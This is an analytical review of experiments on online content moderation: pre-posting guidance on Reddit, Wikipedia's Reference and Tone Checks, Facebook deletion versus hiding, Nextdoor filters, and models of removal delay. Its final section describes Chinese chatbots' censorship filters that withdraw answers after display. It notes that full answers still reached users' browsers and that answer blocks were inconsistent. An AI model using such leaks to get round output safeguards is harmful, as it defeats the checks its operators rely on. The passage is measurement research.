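| Edits with a new reference | 9.6% of 624 | 14.8% of 3,269 |
| All eligible edits | 25.6% of 9,078 | 23.4% of 8,255 |

The revert rate was higher in the test group for both kinds of edit, yet lower overall. This can happen because the check moved many edits from the first row (no source) to the second (with a source), where reverts are much rarer. People who add a source only when asked probably write somewhat weaker edits than those who add one unasked, which raises the rate in the second row. The rate also rises in the first row, because the people left there could not or would not find a source.

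Adding a reference also doesn't guarantee that an edit is good. The share of all new-content edits that included a new reference but were still reverted rose from 2.0% to 6.2%. Neisler planned further work on what kinds of sources people were adding. Until someone examines those sources, the rise in references is stronger evidence that people complied with the request than that readers got better information.

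The check also kept some people from publishing their edits. Of the people who tried to publish an edit that qualified for the check, 10% fewer succeeded in the test group than in the control group. The completion rate fell by 13.5 percentage points (24.3%) on mobile but only 2.3 points on desktop, presumably because finding and formatting a source is harder on a phone.

The check may have had a lasting benefit. People who saw it and went on to publish were 16% more likely than the comparison group to return in their second month and make an edit that survived. But this result excludes people who gave up at the check, a weakness it shares with Reddit's figures for successful posters.

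### The English Wikipedia test

The English edition did not yet have Reference Check, and volunteers there had asked about it, so the Wikimedia Foundation ran a separate test from 8 November to 8 December 2025. The Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* gives two very different estimates of the effect on references.

| Edits with a new reference | Control group | Test group |
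|---|---|---|
| **By assigned group, whether or not the check appeared** | | |
| All | 56.3% | 68.3% |
| Desktop | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| Mobile | 22.0% | 47.8% |
| **Only edits that triggered the check, or would have** | | |
| Desktop | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Mobile | 2.8% | 48.9% |

The first three rows are the intention-to-treat results, which count published edits that included a new reference and survived for 48 hours. The last two rows cover only edits that survived, and give a closer estimate of the effect of seeing the check. On mobile, the intention-to-treat increase is 2.2-fold and the increase among surviving edits is 17.5-fold. The second figure is so large mainly because hardly any eligible mobile edits in the control group had a reference.

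Wikipedia's *Tech news* (2026) used the larger figure, 17 times as many sourced edits, when it announced that the feature had reached every Wikipedia. That figure applies to edits that triggered the check, not to all edits by mobile newcomers.

The evidence on reverts is less certain. On desktop, 22.1% of edits where the check appeared were reverted, against 24.5% of comparable control edits. On mobile, the rates were 33.3% and 43.6%. Simpler comparisons favoured the check, most clearly on mobile, but under the Foundation's most conservative model the difference could be due to chance. The Foundation also reports that more edits were "constructive", but this is the same result, because it defines a constructive edit as one that is not reverted within 48 hours.

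When the analysts accounted for whether an edit included a new reference, the check's apparent advantage on mobile shrank and was no longer statistically clear. This fits the idea that the check reduces reverts by getting people to add sources, but does not prove it, since people who add sources may also write better edits in other respects.

There is stronger evidence that the reminders lead to more unfinished edits. The completion rate fell from 94.0% to 87.6% on desktop and from 74.1% to 69.4% on mobile, and the overall decrease was statistically significant. The drop on mobile was much smaller than in 2024, for reasons that are unclear from the test.

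The people who gave up may have been slightly experienced editors rather than complete beginners. In the first two weeks, completion rose from 84.3% to 87.1% among newcomers who saw the check but fell from 93.8% to 87.8% among people who had already made a few edits, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Reference Check (en.wiki) leading indicators*. These early breakdowns need more data, but they are evidence against the assumption that an extra step mainly drives away the least experienced.

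### Tone Check

Wikipedia's editors also revert promotional writing, which they call "peacock" language. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, 56% of the new-content edits that newer volunteers published contained peacock words, and experienced editors were 46.7% more likely to revert those edits than other edits. Tone Check uses a language model to detect such wording and asks the author to reconsider it. The author can revise the text or dismiss the suggestion.

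A randomised test of Tone Check began in September 2025 on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers 8 to 22 September. The check appeared in only 125 (9%) of the 1,377 new-content edits that the test group published. In 57% of the edits where it appeared, the author dismissed at least one suggestion.

The completion rate was 66.7% when the check appeared and 68.3% for comparable control edits. Reverts were 5.3% lower on desktop and 19% lower on mobile, but with so few edits these differences could be due to chance. Authors who revised their wording were reverted at almost half the rate of the control group. That figure is weak evidence of the check's effect, because it covers only the people who took the advice.

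According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, the Foundation had decided in advance to expand the feature if more edits were both neutral in tone and not reverted. It would pause if the completion rate fell by 20% or more, or if the check made no difference to tone. After the test, it scheduled Tone Check to become the default for newer editors on the three Wikipedias in the week of 23 March 2026. This decision suggests that the final results were favourable, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

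The Foundation has had clearer success with Paste Check, which addresses a more easily defined problem. When a newcomer pastes in text that she probably did not write, it prompts her to consider whether the text infringes copyright. In a test on 22 wikis, the proportion of edits reverted was 18% lower with the check than in the control group.

### Better contributions or discouraged contributors?

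A falling removal rate can mean that people improved their contributions or that they gave up. On Reddit, fewer submissions account for most of the drop in removals. Moderators and automatic tools removed 30,232 of the control group's posts and 21,995 of the guided group's, a difference of 8,237. This difference consists of the 6,978 fewer posts that guided users submitted and the 1,259 more of their posts that survived.

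Some of the 6,978 missing submissions are repeat attempts that guided users didn't need to make, rather than posts that somebody gave up on. If a user in the control group forgets the question mark in the title, loses her post and submits it again correctly, she has made two submissions to get one surviving post. A guided user who corrects the title before posting needs only one. Repeat attempts of this kind could also explain why guided users started fewer posts, a result that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found curious.

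The 1,259 extra surviving posts are the number that guidance saved from removal minus any acceptable posts it discouraged. If it discouraged 1,000 acceptable posts, for example, it must have saved about 2,259. The experiment cannot measure the two effects separately, and some of the saved posts may have broken the rules without anyone noticing. Even so, more posts survived than before, so guidance did not simply shrink these communities.

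In the 2024 Wikipedia test, by contrast, fewer edits survived in the test group than in the control group. Subtracting the reverted edits in Neisler's table leaves 6,758 edits in the control group and 6,321 in the test group, a difference of 437. Group size probably doesn't explain this, because the two groups published almost the same number of edits that did not qualify for the check (1,797 and 1,817). The test group had 2,222 more surviving edits with a new reference, but 2,659 fewer without one.

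Whether this was a good exchange depends on the value of unsourced text. An unsourced edit that survives for 48 hours may be accurate and useful, or other editors may not have noticed it yet. Someone who cares mainly about verifiability would welcome the exchange, but someone who worries that Wikipedia is losing new volunteers might not.

The next table gives a similar estimate for English Wikipedia, multiplying the completion rates by the revert and reference rates to show what would happen to 1,000 eligible attempts to publish. The estimate is rough because the Foundation calculated these rates separately and they may not cover exactly the same edits.

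| Per 1,000 attempts | Desktop, control | Desktop, check shown | Mobile, control | Mobile, check shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 940 | 876 | 741 | 694 |
| Reverted within 48 hours | 230 | 194 | 323 | 231 |
| Left standing | 710 | 682 | 418 | 463 |
| Left standing with a new reference | 218 | 465 | 12 | 226 |

On desktop, the check more than doubled the number of surviving edits with a reference but reduced the total number of surviving edits by about 4%. On mobile, both numbers rose. The rise in the mobile total depends on the fall in reverts, which is uncertain under the most conservative model. The rise in surviving edits with a reference is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

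The revert rate alone would not show the loss on desktop because, like OpenWeb's approval rate, it can improve when people give up. The number of surviving contributions per attempt accounts for both improved and abandoned edits.

### Why specific rules suit this method

Software can tell without error whether a title ends in a question mark, and the author can fix it quickly without changing what she wanted to say. An insult is harder to detect and to fix, because a classifier may misjudge it and the author may want to keep the part that breaks the rule. In 2024, about 40% of published edits in which Reference Check appeared included a new reference, compared with 7% of eligible control edits. On Twitter, only about 7% of replies that triggered a warning were revised into inoffensive ones. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is what one would expect if people find it easier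 to add something missing than to take back something they meant.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain this partly by motive. They distinguish people who break a rule in good faith, because they don't know it, from those who break it knowingly. A reminder gives the first group the information they need, but it may also help the second group by showing them which words to disguise.

However, ignorance of the rules cannot be the whole explanation. If Post Guidance worked mainly by teaching people unfamiliar rules, it should have helped newcomers most, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect between people who had visited the community in the previous 90 days and those who had not. Regular visitors may also never have read the rules, or they may know them and forget. If they forget, a reminder would have to appear every time, and its success would not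 show that people had learned to follow the rules without it.

Rewording also cannot fix a post that breaks certain concrete rules, such as a request for tech support in a community that forbids such requests. The best result is that the person asks elsewhere, which the experiment would record as an abandoned draft. Post Guidance therefore discouraged some contributions that should have been discouraged.

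Tone Check lies between the two extremes because promotional language is a matter of judgement, but the author can usually remove it and keep the facts. The Wikimedia Foundation tested the feature with volunteers who tried to find its weaknesses, then changed the message to make its uncertainty clearer. Its developers also considered lowering the classifier's threshold so that the check would appear in more than 9% of edits, but decided not to do so mid-experiment.

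A check that depends on judgement is also harder to extend to other languages. Reference Check needs little more than a character count and a test for a citation, so it can work in almost any language. Tone Check uses a model that supports 17 languages. The Wikimedia Foundation wants about 1,000 labelled examples for each additional language to test whether the model is precise enough.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that language models could let moderators apply rules such as "be kind", which no list of keywords can capture. Moderators would lose some control, though. With a pattern such as `\?$`, they know exactly which drafts Reddit will block and can tell the writer exactly what to change, but neither they nor the writer could be sure what a model would classify as kind.

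## Does removing or hiding posts change how people behave afterwards?

Deleting a comment can improve its author's later behaviour, at least when the platform tells them about it. In a Facebook study, people who had a comment deleted and received a warning committed about half as many violations over the next week as similar people whose comments mostly stayed up in a less visible form. Hiding a comment without telling its author had no measurable effect. People may change because they learn that the platform has acted, but deletion and hiding differ in other ways too, and existing studies do not separate them.

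### Comments on either side of a threshold

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote on Facebook between June and August 2022. Horta Ribeiro and West later worked on Post Guidance, and Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from everyone except readers who changed their settings to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook immediately deleted the comment, leaving no sign of it for other users, and sent its author a warning.

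A randomised trial would have meant leaving some threats in place, which could harm people and which malicious users might exploit. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design instead, comparing comments just above each threshold with comments just below it. They had to allow for exceptions, because Facebook might delete a comment below the threshold after a user reported it, or another system might spare a comment above it. Crossing the threshold therefore raised the probability of deletion without taking it all the way from 0 to 1. A "fuzzy" version of the design corrects for this with a division:

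effect of deletion = (jump in later violations at the threshold) ÷ (jump in the probability of deletion at the threshold)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors just above the threshold later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than authors just below it, and that crossing the threshold raises the probability of deletion by 50 percentage points. Crossing it then changes whether a post is deleted for only half of the authors, so deletion must have prevented an average of 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 violations for each of them. "Deletion" here includes the warning, since Facebook always combined the two.

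### What authors did after a deletion

The next table shows results for first offenders, meaning people with no other recent violation. A violation is any later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. The figures are running totals per person, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Days after deletion | Change in violations | Change in comments and posts written |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) |
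| 14 | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) |
| 21 | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) |
| 28 | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) |

Authors just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first seven days, so deletion cut violations by about half and commenting by about a third. If people had commented a third less but broken the rules at the same rate per comment, violations would have fallen by about 0.08. By this rough calculation, about two thirds of the first week's improvement came from people commenting less, and the rest from their breaking the rules less often per comment.

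Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people gradually went back to commenting as much as before but continued to break fewer rules. Their estimates support this but are too imprecise to confirm it. The figures are running totals, so the 28-day reduction in rule-breaking (0.192) includes the reduction from the first week (0.117). The 28-day interval also contains 0.117, so the whole effect could have come in that week. For commenting, the 28-day interval includes a larger drop than the one in the first week. The 28-day follow-up covered fewer people than the seven-day one (60,175 compared with 162,149), presumably because many of the comments came too late in the summer to be followed for that long.

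Repeat offenders responded similarly. Their violations fell by 0.107 over seven days and by 0.277 over 28 days, with no clear change in how much they wrote. Facebook also suspended these users from posting for 24 hours. The researchers excluded the suspension day from the count, but the suspension may still have affected how users behaved afterwards.

All of these figures depend on Facebook's own moderation to identify violations, so someone who learned to disguise threats well enough to avoid detection would look the same in the data as someone who stopped making them.

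### What other people in the thread did

Early deletions also affected the rest of the conversation. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, a deletion led to 0.95 fewer violations and 13.2 fewer comments afterwards, compared with averages of 1.5 violations and 27.7 comments in similar threads just below the threshold. When the researchers excluded the person whose comment was deleted, violations still fell by 0.88 and comments by 7.4, so most of both reductions came from other people.

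The effect in longer threads was not significant, but the interval for violations there runs from a reduction of 3.0 to an increase of 7.6, so the effect could be as large as in short threads.

The other participants had received no warning, so a warning can't have changed their behaviour directly. Deletion may have spared them a provocation they would otherwise have answered. But Facebook normally hid even the comments just below the deletion threshold, so only readers who had chosen to show all comments were likely to see them. The warning may also have led the person warned to drop the argument, leaving the others with less to reply to.

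### What hiding changed

Hiding a comment on Facebook had almost no effect on its author. Over seven days, first offenders' violations changed by +0.007 (interval −0.011 to 0.026). The study included 723,278 people near the threshold for hiding, enough to rule out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one after deletion. Hiding had no significant effect on other people in the thread either.

Two randomised trials on Nextdoor, where people join under their real names and talk to their neighbours, tested the effects of hiding offensive content from members. Grüning and Katsaros analysed 100,000 members in each trial, half of whom had such content hidden. Katsaros had also led the Twitter experiment on pre-posting warnings.

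| | First trial (2022) | Second trial (2023–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Content that Nextdoor could hide | Comments | Posts and comments in the newsfeed |
| Condition for hiding it | A member reported it, and a model predicted that moderators would remove it | Perspective API scored it 0.70 or higher for toxicity when its author posted it |
| Views of offensive content | Comments down 12% | Posts down 95%, comments down about 70% |
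| Visits to Nextdoor | No significant change | No significant change |
| Offensive content written | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first trial, members could click to see the hidden comments, but they did so less than 1% of the time. The filter reduced views only slightly, mainly because it acted only after somebody reported a comment, by which time many people had read it. To avoid this delay in the second trial, Nextdoor scored content almost as soon as it appeared. It also held back notifications that would have drawn people to offensive posts.

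Even with the much stronger filter, members visited as often, read as much and wrote as much as the control group. The only measure of behaviour that differed was the average toxicity of the comments they viewed, which fell by 4.8%, compared with 2.6% in the control group.

These trials assigned the filter to readers, not authors, although Grüning and Katsaros present the results as an extension of Facebook's finding on hiding. Members in the filtered group saw fewer insults from other people. But whichever group a member was in, Nextdoor hid her own insults from others in the filtered group and showed them to everyone in the control group. The trials can therefore show whether people behave better when they see less offensive content, but not how authors react when a platform hides their own posts.

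The trials also measured effects on visits much more precisely than effects on offensive writing. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the margin of error for visits was about 2% in the first trial and under 5% in the second, so hiding offensive content clearly did not drive many people away. Offensive comments were rare, at about 0.002 per person in the second trial, so the margin of error for writing them was around a third of the average in both trials. The Nextdoor trials could easily have missed an effect as small as the 6% reduction in offensive replies from Twitter's warnings.

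In a large experiment reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users shared fewer toxic posts, mostly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind rather than because they restrained themselves. Nextdoor's filter did not reduce how much people viewed, which may be one reason their own posts did not change.

### Removals by human moderators

On ChangeMyView, the Reddit debate forum where Chang and colleagues tested ConvoWizard, removal serves as a public reprimand because a moderator usually replies to the removed comment with the reason and instructions for appealing. A third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban.

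In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) examined the 22,788 comments that the forum's moderators had removed by March 2018. In a simple before-and-after comparison, commenters broke fewer rules after a removal. But their violations had been rising beforehand, so some may have been at their angriest when the comment was removed and would have calmed down anyway.

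To separate these explanations, the researchers took advantage of moderators' delays. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some authors went on commenting in the meantime. During that time they had already written the offending comment but not yet been punished for it. The researchers compared each author's last comment before the removal (*c*<sub>−1</sub>) with the first one after it (*c*<sub>1</sub>). They then matched her with an author whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer, and made the same comparison for him around the moment when she had lost hers (*c*′<sub>−1</sub> and *c*′<sub>1</sub>). Nothing had happened to him at that moment, so any change in his comments reflected only the passing of time. If *y* is 1 for a comment that moderators eventually removed and 0 for any other, the effect of removal is the average of:

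[*y*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) − *y*(*c*<sub>−1</sub>)] − [*y*(*c*′<sub>1</sub>) − *y*(*c*′<sub>−1</sub>)]

Srinivasan and colleagues found that removal reduced violations, both in the discussion where it happened and elsewhere on the forum. The evidence is moderate, with a p-value below 0.05 in each case. They found no significant change in swearing and could not attribute any improvement in the quality of people's contributions to the removal.

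These results cover only the next comment, so they do not show whether the improvement lasted. They also leave out anyone who quit after a removal, and people who had lost a comment left the forum somewhat more often than other members. The method also cannot separate the effect of losing the comment from the effects of the public reprimand and the approaching ban, because all three came together.

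### Removal with and without an explanation

Reddit moderators can remove a post with or without explaining why, so researchers can study the effect of explanations more directly. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations lowered the odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators did not lower the odds significantly more than those from bots.

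*Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu, 2026) compared changes in the behaviour of Reddit users who had a post removed with changes among other users, using data on about 10,000 people in 40 communities. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that people broke fewer rules after a removal and their posts received more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when moderators explained the removal or pointed to the guidelines.

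Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when the author seems to have made an honest mistake, and such authors would probably do better next time even without an explanation.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why the post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. However, a vague explanation may do little good. When users of the forum software Discourse discussed the Reddit research in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, one complained that Discourse's "inappropriate" label gave authors too little information.

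*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users after 11.8 million moderation messages to examine whether it matters who delivers the explanation. People who heard from a bot were the most likely to keep posting without repeated removals, while those who heard from a shared moderator-team account were the most likely to cut back sharply on posting. This may be because bots handle simpler violations that are easier to correct. Longer explanations and more personal wording were associated with less resistance in routine cases, but could backfire when the violation was serious. Everyone studied received a message, so the study cannot show what would have happened without one.

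It is less clear whether other readers learn from an explanation. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that people who saw explanations addressed to others later posted more. But Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, point out that moderators did not remove a smaller share of these onlookers' posts. They suggest that an explanation means little to people who never saw the post it refers to. Shan and Qiu, by contrast, found signs that users learned from seeing other people's posts removed.

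### When people know and still don't change

Evidence on blocks and bans suggests that even an obvious penalty does not reliably improve people's behaviour. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) followed Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block, which was meant to deter further misconduct and bring them back into the community. Within six months, 18% of established members had broken the rules again and 30% had left. These figures do not show what the same people would have done without a block.

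*Social media moderation and content generation* (2026) examined temporary bans on a platform where people answer questions. After their bans ended, users wrote more answers than before, but of lower quality. Quality rose, however, among users who had previously received badges or other recognition from the platform. A ban may therefore improve the behaviour of people who feel attached to a community but provoke those who do not.

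The chatbot experiment by Foote and colleagues tested what a conversation with the commenter adds to removal, since the control group had also had toxic comments removed. Only 12% of the people invited took part. The researchers assigned them to groups after they had agreed, so willingness to talk cannot explain any difference between the groups.

In the first wave, the invitation mentioned the removed comment. About 20% of people accepted, but 29% of the conversations contained hostility and only 12% contained any self-reflection. For the second wave, the researchers made the invitation more general and told the chatbot to dwell less on the comment. Acceptance fell to 9%, but the share of conversations with hostility fell to 11% and the share with self-reflection rose to 34%. The better conversations did not measurably improve behaviour.

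One likely reason is that the hostile conversations tended to be with people who had a history of toxic comments, while the reflective ones were more often with people who rarely offended and so had little room to improve. Many participants also said they had known their comment was toxic when they wrote it, so telling them gave them no new information. The experiment divided its 893 participants among two control groups and five versions of the chatbot, so it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

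### Does telling the author make the difference?

Grüning and Katsaros think the simplest explanation for Facebook's results is that Facebook notified authors when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them. The study's design supports this more strongly than they mention. Comments near the deletion threshold were usually hidden if they weren't deleted, so most readers would have missed them either way. The biggest difference for the author was that deletion came with a warning. The Reddit research on explanations also fits this explanation, as does the Twitter experiment, where warned users later wrote fewer offensive drafts even though Twitter deleted nothing.

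However, a Facebook user who has had one comment deleted faces a day's suspension if it happens again, so the warning may work because she fears the penalty rather than because she has learned what the rules allow. A platform that tried to copy the result with a friendly notice and no penalty might achieve much less.

Deletion also ends a conversation more completely than hiding does. Readers who choose to show all comments can still reply to a hidden threat, and their replies may draw the author into writing another. Nobody can reply to a comment once Facebook deletes it, so deletion could reduce the author's later violations even if she never read the warning.

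Finally, comments near the deletion threshold scored higher than those near the hiding threshold, so the people who wrote them may have had more bad behaviour to give up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that hiding comments at a different score might have had an effect. They also suspect that they underestimated the full effect of deletion, because they could compare it only with hiding and not with leaving the comment alone.

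### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A platform could test these explanations by taking comments from a narrow range of scores and randomly assigning their authors to four groups.

| | Author not told | Author told |
|---|---|---|
| **Comment hidden** | Facebook's existing way of hiding | Notice without deletion |
| **Comment deleted** | Deletion without notice | Facebook's existing way of deleting |

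If authors improve because they are notified, both "told" groups should improve by about the same amount, and deletion without notice should achieve no more than hiding. If they improve because deletion ends the argument, they should improve even when nobody tells them about it. Since all the comments would have similar scores, differences in severity could not explain the result. To measure the effect of the threat, the platform could mention a possible suspension to half of the notified authors and only state the rule to the other half.

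The "deletion without notice" group would be the hardest to arrange, because an author may look for her comment and find it gone. To prevent this, the platform would have to deceive her by continuing to show it to her alone. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify authors when they remove or demote their content, so neither "not told" group would be easy to justify there. A platform that does not yet send such notices could still learn a good deal by introducing them for a random half of authors first. Grüning and Katsaros also list hiding with notice among the variants not yet tested.

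Human raters who don't know which group an author is in should judge the later comments. Authors who know that a filter caught them have more reason to disguise their next threat, so using the same filter to count later threats would overstate the benefit of telling them.

The experiment would not have to be very large. In the Facebook study, the reduction in violations over seven days was 0.108 standard deviations. A platform would need about 1,350 authors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size between two groups, or 5,400 authors across all four groups. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. The Facebook study found more than 160,000 first offenders near the deletion threshold in three months.

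## How much has been read before removal takes effect?

When a platform deletes a post a day after it appeared, most of its potential readers may have already seen it. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, estimate that removing news providers' posts from Facebook prevented only 24% to 30% of the engagement the posts would have received. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so withdrawing it after that person has read it may protect nobody.

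### A formula for exposure

Suppose that the number of new views a post receives per hour falls by half every *h* hours. This period is the post's half-life. If the platform removes the post after a delay of *d* hours, the share of views that removal comes too late to prevent is:

share already seen = 1 − 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>

If removal takes effect after 24 hours and the half-life is also 24 hours, half of the views have already happened. If the half-life is one hour, the viewing rate has halved 24 times by then, and removal prevents only about one view in 17 million.

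Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quote half-lives for typical posts on several platforms. The last two columns apply the formula to these half-lives.

| Platform | Half-life | Seen before removal at 24 hours | Delay that would still prevent 90% of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | Almost 100% | 4 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 99.99% | 16 minutes |
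| Instagram | 20 hours | 56% | 3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 50% | 3.6 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 8% | 32 hours |

The formula leaves out resharing, which puts a post in front of a new audience and starts a new round of views. It also omits screenshots and copies on other services, which stay up after the platform deletes the original. Both omissions make removal look more effective than it is. But people often keep reading a post for longer than the formula implies, so a late removal can still prevent some views.

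An average delay can also mislead, because some posts may be removed much sooner than the average. Suppose every post has the same chance of removal in each hour, and the average delay is 24 hours. About 4% of posts disappear within the first hour. If views have a half-life of one hour, removal prevents about 6% of them, compared with practically none if every post stays up for exactly 24 hours. This is one reason Nextdoor's instant filter could cut views of offensive posts by 95%, when the filter that waited for reports had cut views of offensive comments by only 12%.

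### Two models of removal deadlines

Schneider and Rizoiu modelled how harmful posts provoke further harmful posts. They fitted the model to about 758,000 tweets from the second half of 2022 with hashtags such as #climatescam and #americafirst. If each harmful post directly sets off *n* others on average, and *n*<sub>*d*</sub> of those appear before the platform removes it, the model gives:

reduction in harmful posts = (*n* − *n*<sub>*d*</sub>) ÷ (1 − *n*<sub>*d*</sub>)

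For a typical #climatescam discussion, *n* is 0.75 and about 0.647 of those reactions come within 24 hours. The reduction is therefore 0.103 ÷ 0.353, or 29%.

| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts that each one directly sets off | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Half-life | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Direct reactions still to come after 24 hours | 14% | 19% |
| Reduction from removal at 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
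| Reduction from instant removal | 75% | 44% |

The third and fifth rows follow from the paper's equations. With a half-life of 7.5 minutes, the simple formula would leave no reactions to prevent after a day. Schneider and Rizoiu instead assume that reactions fade along a power law, steeply at first and then very slowly. Each late reaction that removal prevents would have set off others, so the benefit multiplies. It is largest for the most viral material. Even instant removal cannot reach 100%, because the total includes the original post.

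The model assumes that the platform also finds every harmful follow-up and removes it after the same delay, which tends to make removal look more effective than it is. Schneider and Rizoiu also assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread alike, and did not identify which tweets were harmful.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated illegal content on a network of about 10,000 accounts, using follower links from Twitter. The simulated users post, and they reshare what appears in their feeds, favouring recent, popular and appealing messages. At each step, the platform removes an illegal post with a fixed probability and deletes it from every feed. Truong and colleagues compared the results with simulations in which the platform removed nothing:

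- With an average delay below nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, the number of views and the number of people reached by about 95% to 100%.
- With an average delay of a day, it cut views and people reached by about 60%.
- Beyond 46 days, it made no appreciable difference to how much illegal content was in circulation.

Removal after a day's delay still prevents most views in Truong and colleagues' model, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu find that it prevents only 13% to 29% of harmful posts. The two studies measure different outcomes and also define the delay differently. Schneider and Rizoiu remove every post at exactly 24 hours, while Truong and colleagues use an average delay of a day, with 63% of posts removed sooner.

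The models also assume very different speeds. Truong and colleagues' simulation appears to advance one day at a time, because it uses daily posting rates and measures delays in days. It would remove 93% of illegal posts at the first step with an average delay of nine hours, and 63% with an average delay of a day. These figures are so close to the reported reductions that the results for short delays may depend more on the length of the step than on how quickly people read. On a platform where half of the reactions come within minutes, nine hours is a long time, so the 95% figure is probably much too optimistic.

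Edelson and colleagues based their estimate on real posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian and the times at which some of them disappeared, but they had to predict how much engagement removal prevented. By the simple formula, with Facebook's half-life of 105 minutes, removing every post after three to three and a half hours would prevent 24% to 30% of engagement. Edelson told Northeastern Global News (2025) that moderation has to work as fast as the algorithm that recommends posts. Most of the removed posts were spam, so the result may not hold for threats or hate speech.

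### How quickly do platforms act?

Truong and colleagues estimated removal delays from a European Union database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. For content that platforms classified as illegal in 2024, the estimated average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

These figures describe a small and unusual part of moderation. Platforms attribute more than 99% of their decisions to breaches of their own terms, even when the content may also be illegal. Most of YouTube's total comes from copyright cases, which have an average delay of 276 days. The estimates for hate speech are much closer, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok.

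TikTok reports faster removal. According to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* (2026), the company took down 96.3% of the videos it removed in Kenya in early 2026 within 24 hours of posting. This figure and the earlier one can both be right, because TikTok counts every kind of violation. Neither includes harmful videos that the company never found.

Official checks on hate speech instead measure the time from a report to a response. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) covers a test in late 2025 in which outside organisations reported suspected hate speech to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), the platforms reviewed 57.7% of 3,356 notices within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the reported content.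 All the platforms except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors, so these percentages are only a rough guide. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s Ofcom accepts X commitments on illegal hate and terror content moderation*, X promised the British regulator Ofcom in May 2026 that it would meet a target of reviewing reports of terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average.

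Even a quick response to a report may come too late. Suppose users report a Facebook post six hours after it appears and the company removes it an hour later. With a half-life of 105 minutes, 91% of the views occur before the report and 94% before the removal. Cutting the response time from an hour to zero would prevent only another 3% of the views. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms already report a median response of under 24 hours, which suggests that much of the delay comes before anybody notices the content.

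Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as the deadline under the EU's Digital Services Act, but Truong and colleagues point out that the Act only requires platforms to act "expeditiously". Truong and colleagues are wary of fixed deadlines, which can push platforms to delete lawful posts to be safe. They recommend removing obvious cases at once and reducing the visibility of doubtful ones during review.

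### Chatbot answers that appeared and vanished

In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek saw answers disappear from their screens. Fortune (2025) reported that, when asked about Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to write about the massacre, then replaced the text with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The German broadcaster DW received an answer about Taiwan's status that disappeared seconds after it was complete.

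These filters were meant for political censorship, and some of what they withdrew was accurate history. A filter for weapons instructions that worked the same way would have the same weakness.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured how much text reaches the user's browser when a chatbot censors its answer. In March 2025, they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in English and two forms of written Chinese. They asked each version five times and recorded the data sent to their browser. When DeepSeek or Qwen blocked an answer midway, the text already sent was on average nearly as long as a complete answer. Baidu's chatbot sent the whole answer even when the page displayed only a word or two. When asked who leads China, Qwen displayed a content warning, but the data sent to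 the browser included a full reply naming Xi Jinping.

Blocks on answers were also inconsistent. Of 349 cases in which a question triggered an answer block at least once, only 29 did so on all five attempts. Blocks on questions were far more consistent, and they left no answer that could leak.

### Holding text back or checking in parallel

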